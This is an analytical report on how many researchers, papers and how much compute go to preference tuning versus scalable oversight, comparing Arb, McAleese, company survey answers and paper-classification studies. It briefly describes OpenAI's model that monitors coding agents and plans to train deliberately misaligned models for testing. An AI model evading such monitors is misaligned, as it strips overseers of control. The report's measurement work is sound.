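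The category also contains methods other than preference tuning, such as steering a finished model by changing its internal activity. One of its subheadings, on using existing models to align further ones, even includes MONA and several papers on debate. Nobody has published how many of the 500 FTEs were research on preference tuning, but if only 100 were, the narrow ratio would be between 2.5 and 12.5.

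The 500 excludes some work on preference tuning. Arb has separate entries for AI-generated alignment data (50–150 FTEs) and the quality of human preference data (20–50 FTEs), and much of this data is for tuning. Adding both entries in full would bring tuning to 570–700 FTEs and raise every ratio by 14% to 40%. Arb describes the 500 as company staff, so it may also exclude academics who publish on DPO.

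### How Arb made its estimates

Arb used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. It gathered more than 3,000 links from paper archives, forums, blogs and conference pages, used language models to filter and pre-sort them, then went through them by hand. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft. Arb also asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. The *Methodology* page describes how Arb collected and sorted papers but gives no procedure for estimating FTEs. It warns that relying on public information leaves the review "off by some additional unknown factor".

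The FTE figures look like rough brackets. Ten entries have the same range, 1–10, on subjects as different as hidden messages in model outputs and AI systems that modify themselves. Arb often gives a single number when an entry covers only one team, such as 15 for the company AE Studio. So 1–10 for supervising AIs that improve AIs probably means "a few people", and there is no particular reason to use the midpoint, 5.5, as an estimate.

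The expert review also missed some errors. In a comment on the published version, someone from AE Studio pointed out that it gave nonexistent titles for three of the company's papers and cited a critique of its work that didn't exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Arb has since corrected the titles. People are much less likely to notice a wrong estimate of how many researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization than a wrong title for their own paper, because no single group knows the correct number.

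These errors don't cast doubt on the large gap between tuning and oversight in Arb's categories. Even if the highest estimate for narrow oversight were too low by a factor of five, the corrected figure would be 200 FTEs, still well short of 500. The errors matter more for determining whether the ratio is 10 or 50.

### Counting organizations instead of agendas

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) starts from a list of organizations. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated 604 FTEs at active technical AI safety organizations and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. He also estimates that the number of technical FTEs has been growing by 21% a year.

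These figures can't isolate scalable oversight, because McAleese assigns each organization to a single category. He puts oversight in "misc technical AI safety research", along with robustness, jailbreaks and anything else that is hard to classify. The active organizations in this category have 190 FTEs in total, but the number working on oversight could be higher, because he counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability and all 50 of AISI's under evaluations. Anthropic has a "scalable alignment" team under Jan Leike, according to the Shallow Review, and AISI works on debate. The miscellaneous category also includes all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs, even though some of them do interpretability.

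One commenter was surprised that Stephen McAleese had counted so few researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had estimated the numbers partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and that he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be underestimating, since both companies had been growing rapidly. He added that his approach has a weakness, because many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

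That weakness is serious for a count in FTEs, which ought to include part-time work. McAleese's earlier figures also suggest that the commenters were right. He counted 55 researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined in 2022, and 85 in 2025. His count for these three fast-growing companies rose by 55%, while his count for the whole field doubled.

McAleese's estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in his 2022 count to more than 100 in his 2025 count. A commenter suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that his current count might be too low by 50–100%, which would put the real total between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese gave two explanations for the change. He now assumed that each organization had always had its present number of staff, which inflates the figures for past years but doesn't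 affect the one for 2025. He had also added more organizations, which supports the commenter's point.

### Why the two counts don't combine

Most of the 500 preference-tuning researchers Arb counts are not among McAleese's 604 technical safety researchers, so dividing 500 by 604 doesn't give the share of safety researchers who work on preference tuning. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 90 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined. Even if all 90 worked in post-training, at least 410 of Arb's 500 would be outside the 604. The overlap is probably close to zero, because McAleese was looking for dedicated safety and interpretability teams.

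A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in the table, objected that McAleese had really counted people who work at AI safety organizations. McAleese agreed and gave the example of someone who identifies as a language model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count leaves out such people, who probably include many preference tuning researchers.

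A similar but less obvious error is to treat McAleese's total of 604 as independent support for the ratio of 12.5 to 62.5 from Arb's figures alone. Dividing 604 by the narrow oversight total of 8–40 gives a similar range, 15 to 76, but only because 604 happens to be close to 500. The new ratio compares all of technical AI safety with oversight. Most of the people McAleese counts work on neither oversight nor preference tuning, since interpretability and evaluation organizations alone account for more than 200 FTEs.

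The Shallow Review's FTE estimates can't be added up to get the size of the whole field, and oversight's percentage of that total would mean very little. The low ends of the estimates, leaving out iterative alignment, add up to more than 1,100, nearly twice McAleese's count. Some of the difference must come from people who appear under several agendas, and some from academics and company staff whom McAleese didn't include, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

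Both numbers in a sound ratio should come from one source and follow the same rule for whom to include. Arb's figures come closer to this standard than any combination of the two sources, but they don't fully meet it. The 500 includes whole teams at companies, regardless of what each member works on, while the oversight entries seem to cover only people who work on a particular research problem. This makes the gap look larger than it would if Arb had applied the narrower rule to both fields.

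### Whether the gap has changed since 2022

Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical safety FTEs in 2022. Going from 300 to 604 in three years is growth of 26% a year, somewhat faster than the 21% he got by fitting an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025. He counts every organization at its present size from the year it was founded, so his total rises only when a new organization starts. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed that this was probably too high.

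The 26% isn't reliable either. His detailed estimate for 2022 was 277 people (range 99 to 558). About 80 of them were independent researchers, students and others outside the organizations he had listed, and his 2025 table includes almost nobody like that, so the two totals cover different groups of people. An earlier model of his, fitted to the 2022 data, had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below his new count. Part of that gap certainly comes from a longer list of organizations, though part could be real growth.

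Arb also thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, but this too is a figure for AI safety as a whole. The earlier Shallow Reviews, from 2023 and 2024, are little help in measuring oversight's share of this growth. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, but Arb attributes the increase both to growth and to a more thorough search. Arb also split some agendas and merged others for 2025, so an entry in one year may not match the entry with the same name in another.

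Even with fixed categories, the FTE ranges would be too wide to show most changes. A group of 10 FTEs that grew by 20% a year would reach 17 after three years, but an estimate of 2–20 would be correct at both dates.

Neither source gives a growth rate for preference tuning, which we would also need to know whether the ratio is rising. A commenter on McAleese's post thought that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. If preference tuning grew by 35% a year and oversight by 21%, McAleese's figure for technical safety, the ratio would rise by about 12% a year, or 39% over three years. The narrow ratio from Arb's figures spans a factor of five, which is far too wide a range to detect a change of that size.

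Neither count seems to have a full successor for 2026, although Arb has considered updating its review continuously instead of once a year. The 2025 numbers may already be well out of date. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times McAleese's whole technical count. Many of these graduates won't find jobs in the field, and no public figure shows how many chose scalable oversight.

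## Team sizes and computing power reported by AI companies

AI companies know what their own staff work on, so they could settle much of the uncertainty in the outside estimates, but they have disclosed very little. In two recent surveys, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number for its safety staff, and neither of its answers separated scalable oversight from other work. Journalists and a court witness have given totals for all safety staff at some companies. The best-known figure for computing power comes from a promise by OpenAI, which people familiar with the work say the company didn't keep.

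### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety twice a year, using public documents and a survey that the companies fill in. Five of the eight companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Five of the nine companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, returned it. They were the same companies, except that Meta responded and xAI did not.

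In both surveys, the institute asked about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" and listed scalable oversight first among the example topics. It requested each team's name, mission and approximate number of FTEs, counting only researchers and research engineers. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as RLHF, from forward-looking research, such as interpretability.

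| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven subteams and projects, including "safety oversight & control"; no number | The same seven plus preparedness; no number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more"; no number | The same; no number |
| Z.ai | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams; 20–30 FTEs | A "Safety Center" for product safety; 10+ FTEs |
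| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team and an AI security team; no number |
| xAI | No answer shown | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai's number fell between the surveys, probably because the two figures cover different teams and not because the company lost half its safety staff. The 2025 figure included its evaluation and post-training teams, while the 2026 figure covers only the Safety Center, which works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and similar protections. We can't find the size of the post-training team by subtracting one figure from the other, because the 2025 figure also includes the evaluation team and "10+" has no upper limit.

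If Z.ai's 2026 answer is complete, the company had no team working mainly on forward-looking safety research. Its tuning-to-oversight ratio would then be undefined, because the denominator would be zero, but oversight's share would be 0%. The share is therefore the better measure for a single company, which may easily have nobody working in a field this small.

OpenAI came closest to naming an oversight team, but it didn't say what "safety oversight & control" involves. The phrase could refer to research on debate and AI-assisted critique, or to monitoring AI agents. Elsewhere in the 2026 survey, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which a frontier-class reasoning model, set to its maximum reasoning effort, reviews the actions and written reasoning of the company's internal coding agents. The system raises an alert when an action may go against the user's intent. OpenAI said it runs on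 all standard internal uses of coding agents.

Here, AI supervises AI on more work than people could read. That would count as scalable oversight under the 2016 definition, which is about making limited human attention go further. But running the monitor every day is no more research than retuning a chatbot for its next release. A measure of computing power would have to include both or exclude both, and including them could change the ratio of oversight to preference tuning a lot in either direction.

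Even complete answers to the institute's question wouldn't have given the ratio of tuning to oversight, because RLHF shares a category with jailbreak prevention and classifiers, and oversight would have to share one with interpretability. The question also covers only safety teams, so a company that sees post-training as product development has no reason to mention it. Z.ai listed its post-training team in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which both do a great deal of preference tuning, listed no such team.

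Counting each person once, under their primary team, prevents double counting but misses work people do outside that team. If 20 people on a post-training team each spent a tenth of their time on oversight, the survey would miss two FTEs of oversight work, which is the low end of Arb's estimate for everyone working on weak-to-strong generalization. Asking researchers how they divide their time would capture this work better than asking companies to list teams.

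### Companies with a named oversight team

Google DeepMind has an "amplified oversight" team within its AGI safety and alignment group, though the survey table doesn't show it. Rohin Shah and other leaders of the group wrote in August 2024 that the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year, or about 90% in total. They gave no headcount, however, and the group also works on interpretability and on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

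At Anthropic, Jan Leike leads the team that the Shallow Review calls "scalable alignment". Anthropic didn't name this team in its survey answers, though it may be part of what the company calls alignment science. A company's answers about its safety teams can therefore fail to show that it has an oversight team, even a well-known one.

OpenAI had a team of this kind, called Superalignment, until May 2024. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor and no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of Boaz Barak, one of the company's researchers. It also found a "Safety Oversight" group inside Safety Systems, the OpenAI safety division with the most subteams. The 2026 survey answer also lists "automating alignment", which sounds like Superalignment's plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Some of the old team's work has therefore probably continued, but it is spread across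 groups that also do other things, and nobody outside the company can count the people doing it.

Staffing and computing figures are no clearer in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports dismissals that became public in October. Losing three people makes little difference to a headcount, but the three said their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. If they are right, OpenAI's safety work will also become harder to measure, because much of what is known about it comes from people who have worked there.

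### Headcounts of all safety staff

In her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous online summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

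Mentat notes that Olson didn't disclose her method or define "safety role", a term that could cover anything from alignment research to policy or content moderation. The average also doesn't show how much the companies differ. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The figure for xAI is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a "meaningful safety team" there in 2026.

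The figure for OpenAI has better support. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Hayden Field reported his testimony for The Verge. Kolter described these groups:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which handles the company's framework for dangerous capabilities
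- alignment, which helps train models in line with human values
- model policy, which writes the "model spec", a document on how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams OpenAI had dissolved.

None of these descriptions mentions supervising work that people can't evaluate. The description of the alignment team could fit ordinary preference tuning, and a model spec is mainly useful for tuning models to follow it. So the 200 people probably include some who work on scalable oversight, some who work on preference tuning, and many who work on neither. Dividing Arb's 500 FTEs for iterative alignment by Kolter's 200 would give a ratio of 2.5, but both numbers could include some of the same people.

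Counts of safety staff depend heavily on who is included. Stephen McAleese's earlier figures, from 2025, imply 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI, less than a tenth of Kolter's total. Unlike McAleese, Kolter included people who write policy and build guardrails for products. Hiring between the two counts can't explain most of the difference.

Olson's total could be an upper limit on the number of oversight researchers at the four companies, if her definition was broad enough to include them all. But it is too high to be useful, because it is more than nine times Arb's highest estimate of 40 FTEs for the whole field under the narrow definition of oversight.

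The 3.4% share is even less informative than the count of 373, because it depends on how many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters the companies employ. According to Mentat, OpenAI was reported three days after the column to be planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If all four companies doubled their total staff but kept the same number of safety staff, the share would fall from 3.4% to 1.7%. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a fairer comparison, although it still wouldn't separate oversight from other safety work.

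Securities filings are also unlikely to show the split. US accounting rules, which apply to Anthropic's 2026 filings, require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development but not to break it down by project. A company would have to volunteer separate figures for preference tuning and scalable oversight.

### Counting names in model reports

Companies often list contributors when they release a model, so one might try to estimate team sizes by counting the names under post-training. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is one of the more helpful sources because it credits people by area. Under "reinforcement learning & alignment" it names about two dozen core contributors, followed by longer lists for particular jobs such as building datasets and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

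Two dozen is a poor estimate of the number of preference tuning researchers at OpenAI at the time. The core list includes people who managed data collection or built infrastructure, and whether their work counts as research is debatable. The list also omits the labelers who supplied the judgments and anyone whose tuning research didn't end up in GPT-4, and it doesn't show how much time each person spent.

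The GPT-4 report also lists Jan Leike as one of two alignment leads. Four months later he was running OpenAI's Superalignment team. A count based on the report would classify him under preference tuning, while a count of OpenAI's teams that summer would classify him under oversight. Both would be correct, since the same people have often done both kinds of work.

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives more detail about how long people worked on the project. Core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds of its duration, and other contributors for at least a fifth. If they worked full-time during those periods, 100 core contributors would represent between 67 and 100 FTEs over the whole project, and 100 other contributors between 20 and 67. But Meta lists everyone alphabetically without identifying who worked on post-training, so this method can estimate only the total for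 the model, not the share for preference tuning. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 has the same limitation because it separates core contributors from other contributors but doesn't group them by area.

A more basic problem is that model reports credit people for work on a released model, so they can't give a tuning-to-oversight ratio. Preference tuning goes into almost every chatbot, so the people who do it are listed. Research on debate or weak-to-strong generalization may not affect any model the company releases for years, so even a complete contributor list would miss most of the people working on scalable oversight.

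### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to run and improve it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

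Scalable oversight was central to the plan, as was generalization from weak supervision, which the team studied in the weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues. The team also planned to work on interpretability and to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models, so the 20% was not a budget for scalable oversight alone.

It was also less than 20% of OpenAI's future computing power, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI set aside a fifth of that amount permanently while its total computing power grew by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, Superalignment's share of the total would be

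$$s(t) = \frac{0.2}{g^t}.$$

If the total doubled every year, the share would be 10% after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. This reading is generous, because OpenAI could also have meant a fixed quantity of computing for the team to use over four years, which would average a quarter as much per year.

Preference tuning has many more researchers than scalable oversight. But if OpenAI had kept its promise, its Superalignment team might have had several times as much computing power as preference tuning, at least at first. This assumes that tuning's share of the company's computing power in 2023 was still close to what it had been for InstructGPT (under 2%). The comparison is rough, because the InstructGPT figure covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that preceded it.

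By most accounts, the Superalignment team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from people on one side of a dispute, but several of them agree, and Leike gave his publicly under his own name.

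In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the promise it had made the year before. The new version isn't limited to the computing power of July 2023, but it is much less specific about what the computing power is for. The Future of Life Institute counts RLHF as product safety, and by that definition OpenAI could keep the 2024 promise by using the whole 20% for preference tuning and none for scalable oversight.

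## Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish everything they accept. In July 2026, the AI Safety Research Tracker had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The post presenting the results, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), reports 2,328 papers on AI safety. Of these, 457 are about "alignment training", the category closest to preference tuning, and 164 are about scalable oversight.

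That is a tuning-to-oversight ratio of 2.8, or a 26% share for oversight. The FTE estimates in Arb's Shallow Review gave a ratio between 12.5 and 62.5, so the gap looks several times smaller when measured in papers than in people. This is probably partly because the Tracker's safety category leaves out many papers on preference tuning.

### How the Tracker classifies papers

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads only a paper's title and abstract. It starts by assigning the paper to one of four classes:

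- AI safety, which the Tracker labels "frontier & misalignment"
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scores how central safety is to it on a 7-point rubric. Papers in the other three classes get no subdomain, so a paper counts towards either side of the ratio only if the model has first classified it as an AI safety paper.

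Since each paper gets a single subdomain, a hard case such as CriticGPT can count as tuning or oversight, but not both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) coded 1,780 AI safety papers by hand for the risks and remedies they discuss, and allowed up to three labels per paper. With labels like that, researchers could report the overlap between tuning and oversight as a separate count.

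The number of safety papers in the Tracker rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, then to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. It reached 999 in 2026 even without NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Only 215 of the 2,328 safety papers date from before 2024, so the totals for tuning and oversight very probably describe mostly recent research. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

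These totals can't show whether the ratio of tuning to oversight has changed. A ratio of 2.8 over eight years could reflect either a steady gap or a wide gap in 2024 that had nearly closed by 2026.

### A second count with almost the same categories

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classifies papers in a similar way to study how AI safety research treats racial harm. It covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the Tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 398 are about alignment training and 113 are about scalable oversight. That is a ratio of 3.5 to 1, with oversight making up 22% of the two groups combined.

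| | Tracker | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 3 | 10 |
| Years | 2019–2026 | 2020–2025 |
| Papers classified | 55,794 | 69,290 |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| **Tuning-to-oversight ratio** | **2.8** | **3.5** |
| **Oversight's share** | **26%** | **22%** |

This isn't independent confirmation, because the two projects use similar methods. They sort papers into nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the Tracker's subdomains appear among Silva's 19. Both use DeepSeek models, and for 2020 to 2025 Silva's conferences include all of the Tracker's. The similar ratios show that the result doesn't depend much on which conferences are included or on the exact prompt, but a scheme with different categories could still give a very different answer.

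Silva looked at more than three times as many conferences as the Tracker and still found 51 fewer oversight papers. The Tracker includes 2026, its biggest year, which could explain the difference. Silva also filtered more strictly. The model first kept all borderline papers, which left 3,172 candidates. It then reread their abstracts and dropped the 990 papers in which safety was only a minor topic.

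Silva defines a safety paper as one about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. "General ML" covers papers with no focus on safety, ethics or reliability, such as work on performance or efficiency. Silva gives separate rules for borderline cases, including privacy, interpretability, social bias and attacks on language models. Preference tuning isn't one of the listed cases, so the model presumably classified those papers one by one without a specific rule.

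Neither subdomain matches its field exactly. In Silva's scheme, alignment training is the only subdomain under the heading "Capability Control & Unlearning". Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge or skills from a trained model, which usually involves no judgments about which outputs are better. If papers on unlearning were counted under alignment training, as the heading suggests, 398 is too high a count for preference tuning within the safety class. Scalable oversight shares its heading with "value learning", the problem of working out what people want. A paper on value learning could easily be ordinary preference tuning, so 113 may be too high a count for scalable oversight as well.

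### Preference tuning outside the safety category

The bigger problem for both counts is research that was never considered as alignment training. The abstract of a routine paper on DPO probably won't mention misalignment or catastrophe. Under Silva's definitions the paper belongs in general ML, and in the Tracker it would probably go under general capabilities.

Scalable oversight has less of this problem. Abstracts of papers on debate or weak-to-strong generalization usually mention that people will need to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so a safety classifier will detect them. Classifiers must miss some oversight research too, especially work on critic models that is presented as a way to write better code. But they probably miss a larger fraction of tuning papers than of oversight papers, which would make the ratios of 2.8 and 3.5 too low.

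The size of the underestimate depends on how many papers on preference tuning exist across all of machine learning. Nobody seems to have published that number, but two broader studies give some idea of the scale.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. The number of papers on reinforcement learning of any kind rose from about 138 to about 1,202 a year. Growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF and related methods were partly responsible. But they don't count RLHF separately, and their total includes a lot of research that uses no human judgments, such as training several agents to act together.

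*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks RLHF as a keyword in 13,388 papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had voted for since May 2023. In mid-2024, RLHF came up in about 25% of the papers on reinforcement learning. By early 2025, RLHF had dropped sharply, and about 65% of these papers mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks whether an answer is correct, also rose. Among papers on large language models, both RLHF and DPO declined.

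Combining the two studies gives a very rough estimate. If 25% of the 1,202 reinforcement learning papers in 2025 were about RLHF, that would be about 300 papers, or about 120 if the share had already fallen to 10%. If alignment training made up its usual 20% of the safety papers in the Tracker, it would account for about 146 papers in 2025. The estimate mixes papers that conferences accepted with papers that were popular online, and the two studies cover different fields, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. It also leaves out most papers on DPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning.

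It is easier to ask how many papers the Tracker would have to be missing. To raise its ratio from 2.8 to 12.5, the bottom of the range from Arb's figures, there would need to be

$$12.5 \times 164 - 457 = 1{,}593$$

further papers on preference tuning among the 53,466 that the Tracker put outside AI safety, assuming no missing papers on oversight. That is 3% of them. With perhaps a few hundred papers a year on RLHF plus those on DPO, 3% is believable, though towards the high end. A ratio of 62.5 would take almost 9,800 missing papers, or 18%, and nothing in the keyword studies suggests that preference tuning is that large.

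The move to verifiable rewards complicates future counts because training on them belongs to neither field. The number of reinforcement learning papers can therefore grow while preference tuning shrinks. Du and colleagues interpret their data as a turn away from preference-based training. That is probably right overall, but GRPO is an optimization algorithm that works just as well with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Some researchers who stopped mentioning RLHF may still be using human judgments with a different algorithm.

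### Papers from the large AI companies

Before the Tracker, the best-known count was the IAPS study by Delaney and colleagues, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes 80 papers on safe AI development, of which 31 (39%) are in the category "enhancing human feedback". The next largest categories are mechanistic interpretability with 19 papers, robustness with 10 and safety evaluations with 9.

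Delaney and colleagues initially reported 61 papers in eight categories, but errors in the code had wrongly excluded some papers. They finished the corrected version, with 80 papers in nine categories, in September 2024.

Someone would still have to split the 31 papers between tuning and oversight, and with so few papers, a handful of decisions would determine the result. The ratio of tuning to oversight papers would be 2.1 if 10 were oversight, and 5.2 if only 5 were. These decisions would also be hard. For example, Oscar Delaney has confirmed that the category includes a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The paper counts as oversight under the problem rule if the weaker model would otherwise struggle to judge the solutions, but arguably as tuning under the technique rule, because the strong model trains on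 the weaker one's verdicts.

The count of 80 papers also depends on how the search worked. Delaney and colleagues looked through the three companies' websites and searched the preprint server arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies and whose title contained certain safety-related terms. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it seemed to have missed about half of his company's output on interpretability, his own field. Delaney explained that the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link on the company's website. He chose not to add them because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

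Conmy also thought that the human feedback category had a "very wide scope" and included nearly any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. If so, the study may have counted tuning papers more generously than interpretability papers. But the title search would tend to miss routine tuning papers, much as the Tracker's first step does. It might not have found a paper with a title like "Faster reward modeling for chatbots".

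Companies differ in what they call a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", a series of interpretability notes, because Anthropic's website calls them papers. They left out Google DeepMind posts that Conmy considered just as good. A company can therefore raise its total by labelling more of its posts as papers.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They kept papers that contained at least one keyword from a list including "safety", "alignment" and "oversight", then had a language model remove those that weren't about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories.

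The eight categories include alignment but not scalable oversight. Strauss and colleagues describe alignment as "post-training" interventions, meaning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. In their instructions to the model, they define it more loosely as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions, and they add deception and power-seeking. Since the word "oversight" was enough to get a paper through the first filter, the data probably include many papers on debate or weak-to-strong generalization. Most would have gone into alignment or into testing and evaluation. The alignment category therefore shouldn't be treated as a count of preference tuning papers, and the lack of an oversight category doesn't mean that oversight papers are missing.

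Their definition of alignment has one advantage over the Tracker's scheme, which is that it includes making models functional and helpful, so a paper about improving a chatbot has a good chance of being counted. A study that kept this definition and added a category for oversight would probably find a ratio higher than 2.8 in the same papers.

Company research pages have been another source. A 2026 analysis used a language model to sort 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other work, based on their titles. Safety's share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis missed. All three companies also don't publish most of their research on improving their best models, so the trends may reflect what the companies choose to publicize.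 The three labels also don't separate preference tuning from scalable oversight.

Secrecy affects ordinary papers too. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Preference tuning makes products better, so a company has more reason to hide a new tuning method than a new result on debate. If companies do hide more of their tuning research, the true ratio of tuning to oversight is again higher than the published one.

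### The objection to counting papers

In the LessWrong thread about the IAPS study, one commenter argued that the three companies had published so few papers that most safety research must happen elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". He agreed with part of the conclusion, since he thought research outside the companies was competitive with research inside them, but he wanted to compare how much progress on safety the research had produced, taking its quality into account.

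Stein-Perlman had already conceded much of this when he shared the study. He called counting papers "crude" because it doesn't account for their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that never becomes a paper. But he thought the best available way to judge companies' safety publications was to count them and perhaps ask friends for their impressions.

A paper count gives every paper the same weight, regardless of its influence or the effort behind it. In preference tuning, the InstructGPT paper took a large team and changed how the industry trains chatbots, while a paper that adds a small term to the DPO loss may take one student a few months.

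A former quantitative trader who posts as Corm ran into the same problem in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026). Corm started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read those that were clearly about AI safety. The resulting database has almost 4,000 papers. Corm judged that most of them weren't substantive, and blamed academic careers, which reward novel papers that other academics cite, whether or not those papers make AI safer.

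That is the impression of one person who is new to the field, but if it is even partly right, it affects the ratio. DPO research takes few enough resources that people can write small, quick papers about it. If weak papers are more common in preference tuning than in scalable oversight, the ratio of preference tuning to scalable oversight is lower for useful research than for all papers. Nobody has tested this. Corm had Claude score each paper for novelty and applicability but advised readers not to rely much on the scores.

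Weighting papers by citations to try to account for quality would make the ratio depend mostly on a few famous papers. For example, the dataset from Strauss and colleagues is missing the main record for InstructGPT, which they say has about 13,000 citations. They credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its generative AI research, so including that record would have increased the company's total by more than 70%. Citation weighting would also favor tuning, because thousands of people who build chatbots cite the methods they use.

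Greenblatt's objection rules out using papers to measure progress. It is a weaker objection to using them to measure attention, which is closer to what a funder needs when asking whether a field is neglected. A paper accepted at a large conference shows that several people thought a topic was worth months of their time. In these data, scalable oversight is a small but clearly established field. It has 164 papers, which makes it the sixth largest of the Tracker's 17 subdomains, well ahead of AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), which has 9.

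Papers can also reveal people whom a headcount misses. The Tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and found them in about 600. For 2026, they found links in 150 of 954 papers. They estimate that they missed about 10% of these links, too few to change the result much. Most people who write safety papers apparently work outside the organizations that someone like Stephen McAleese would list.

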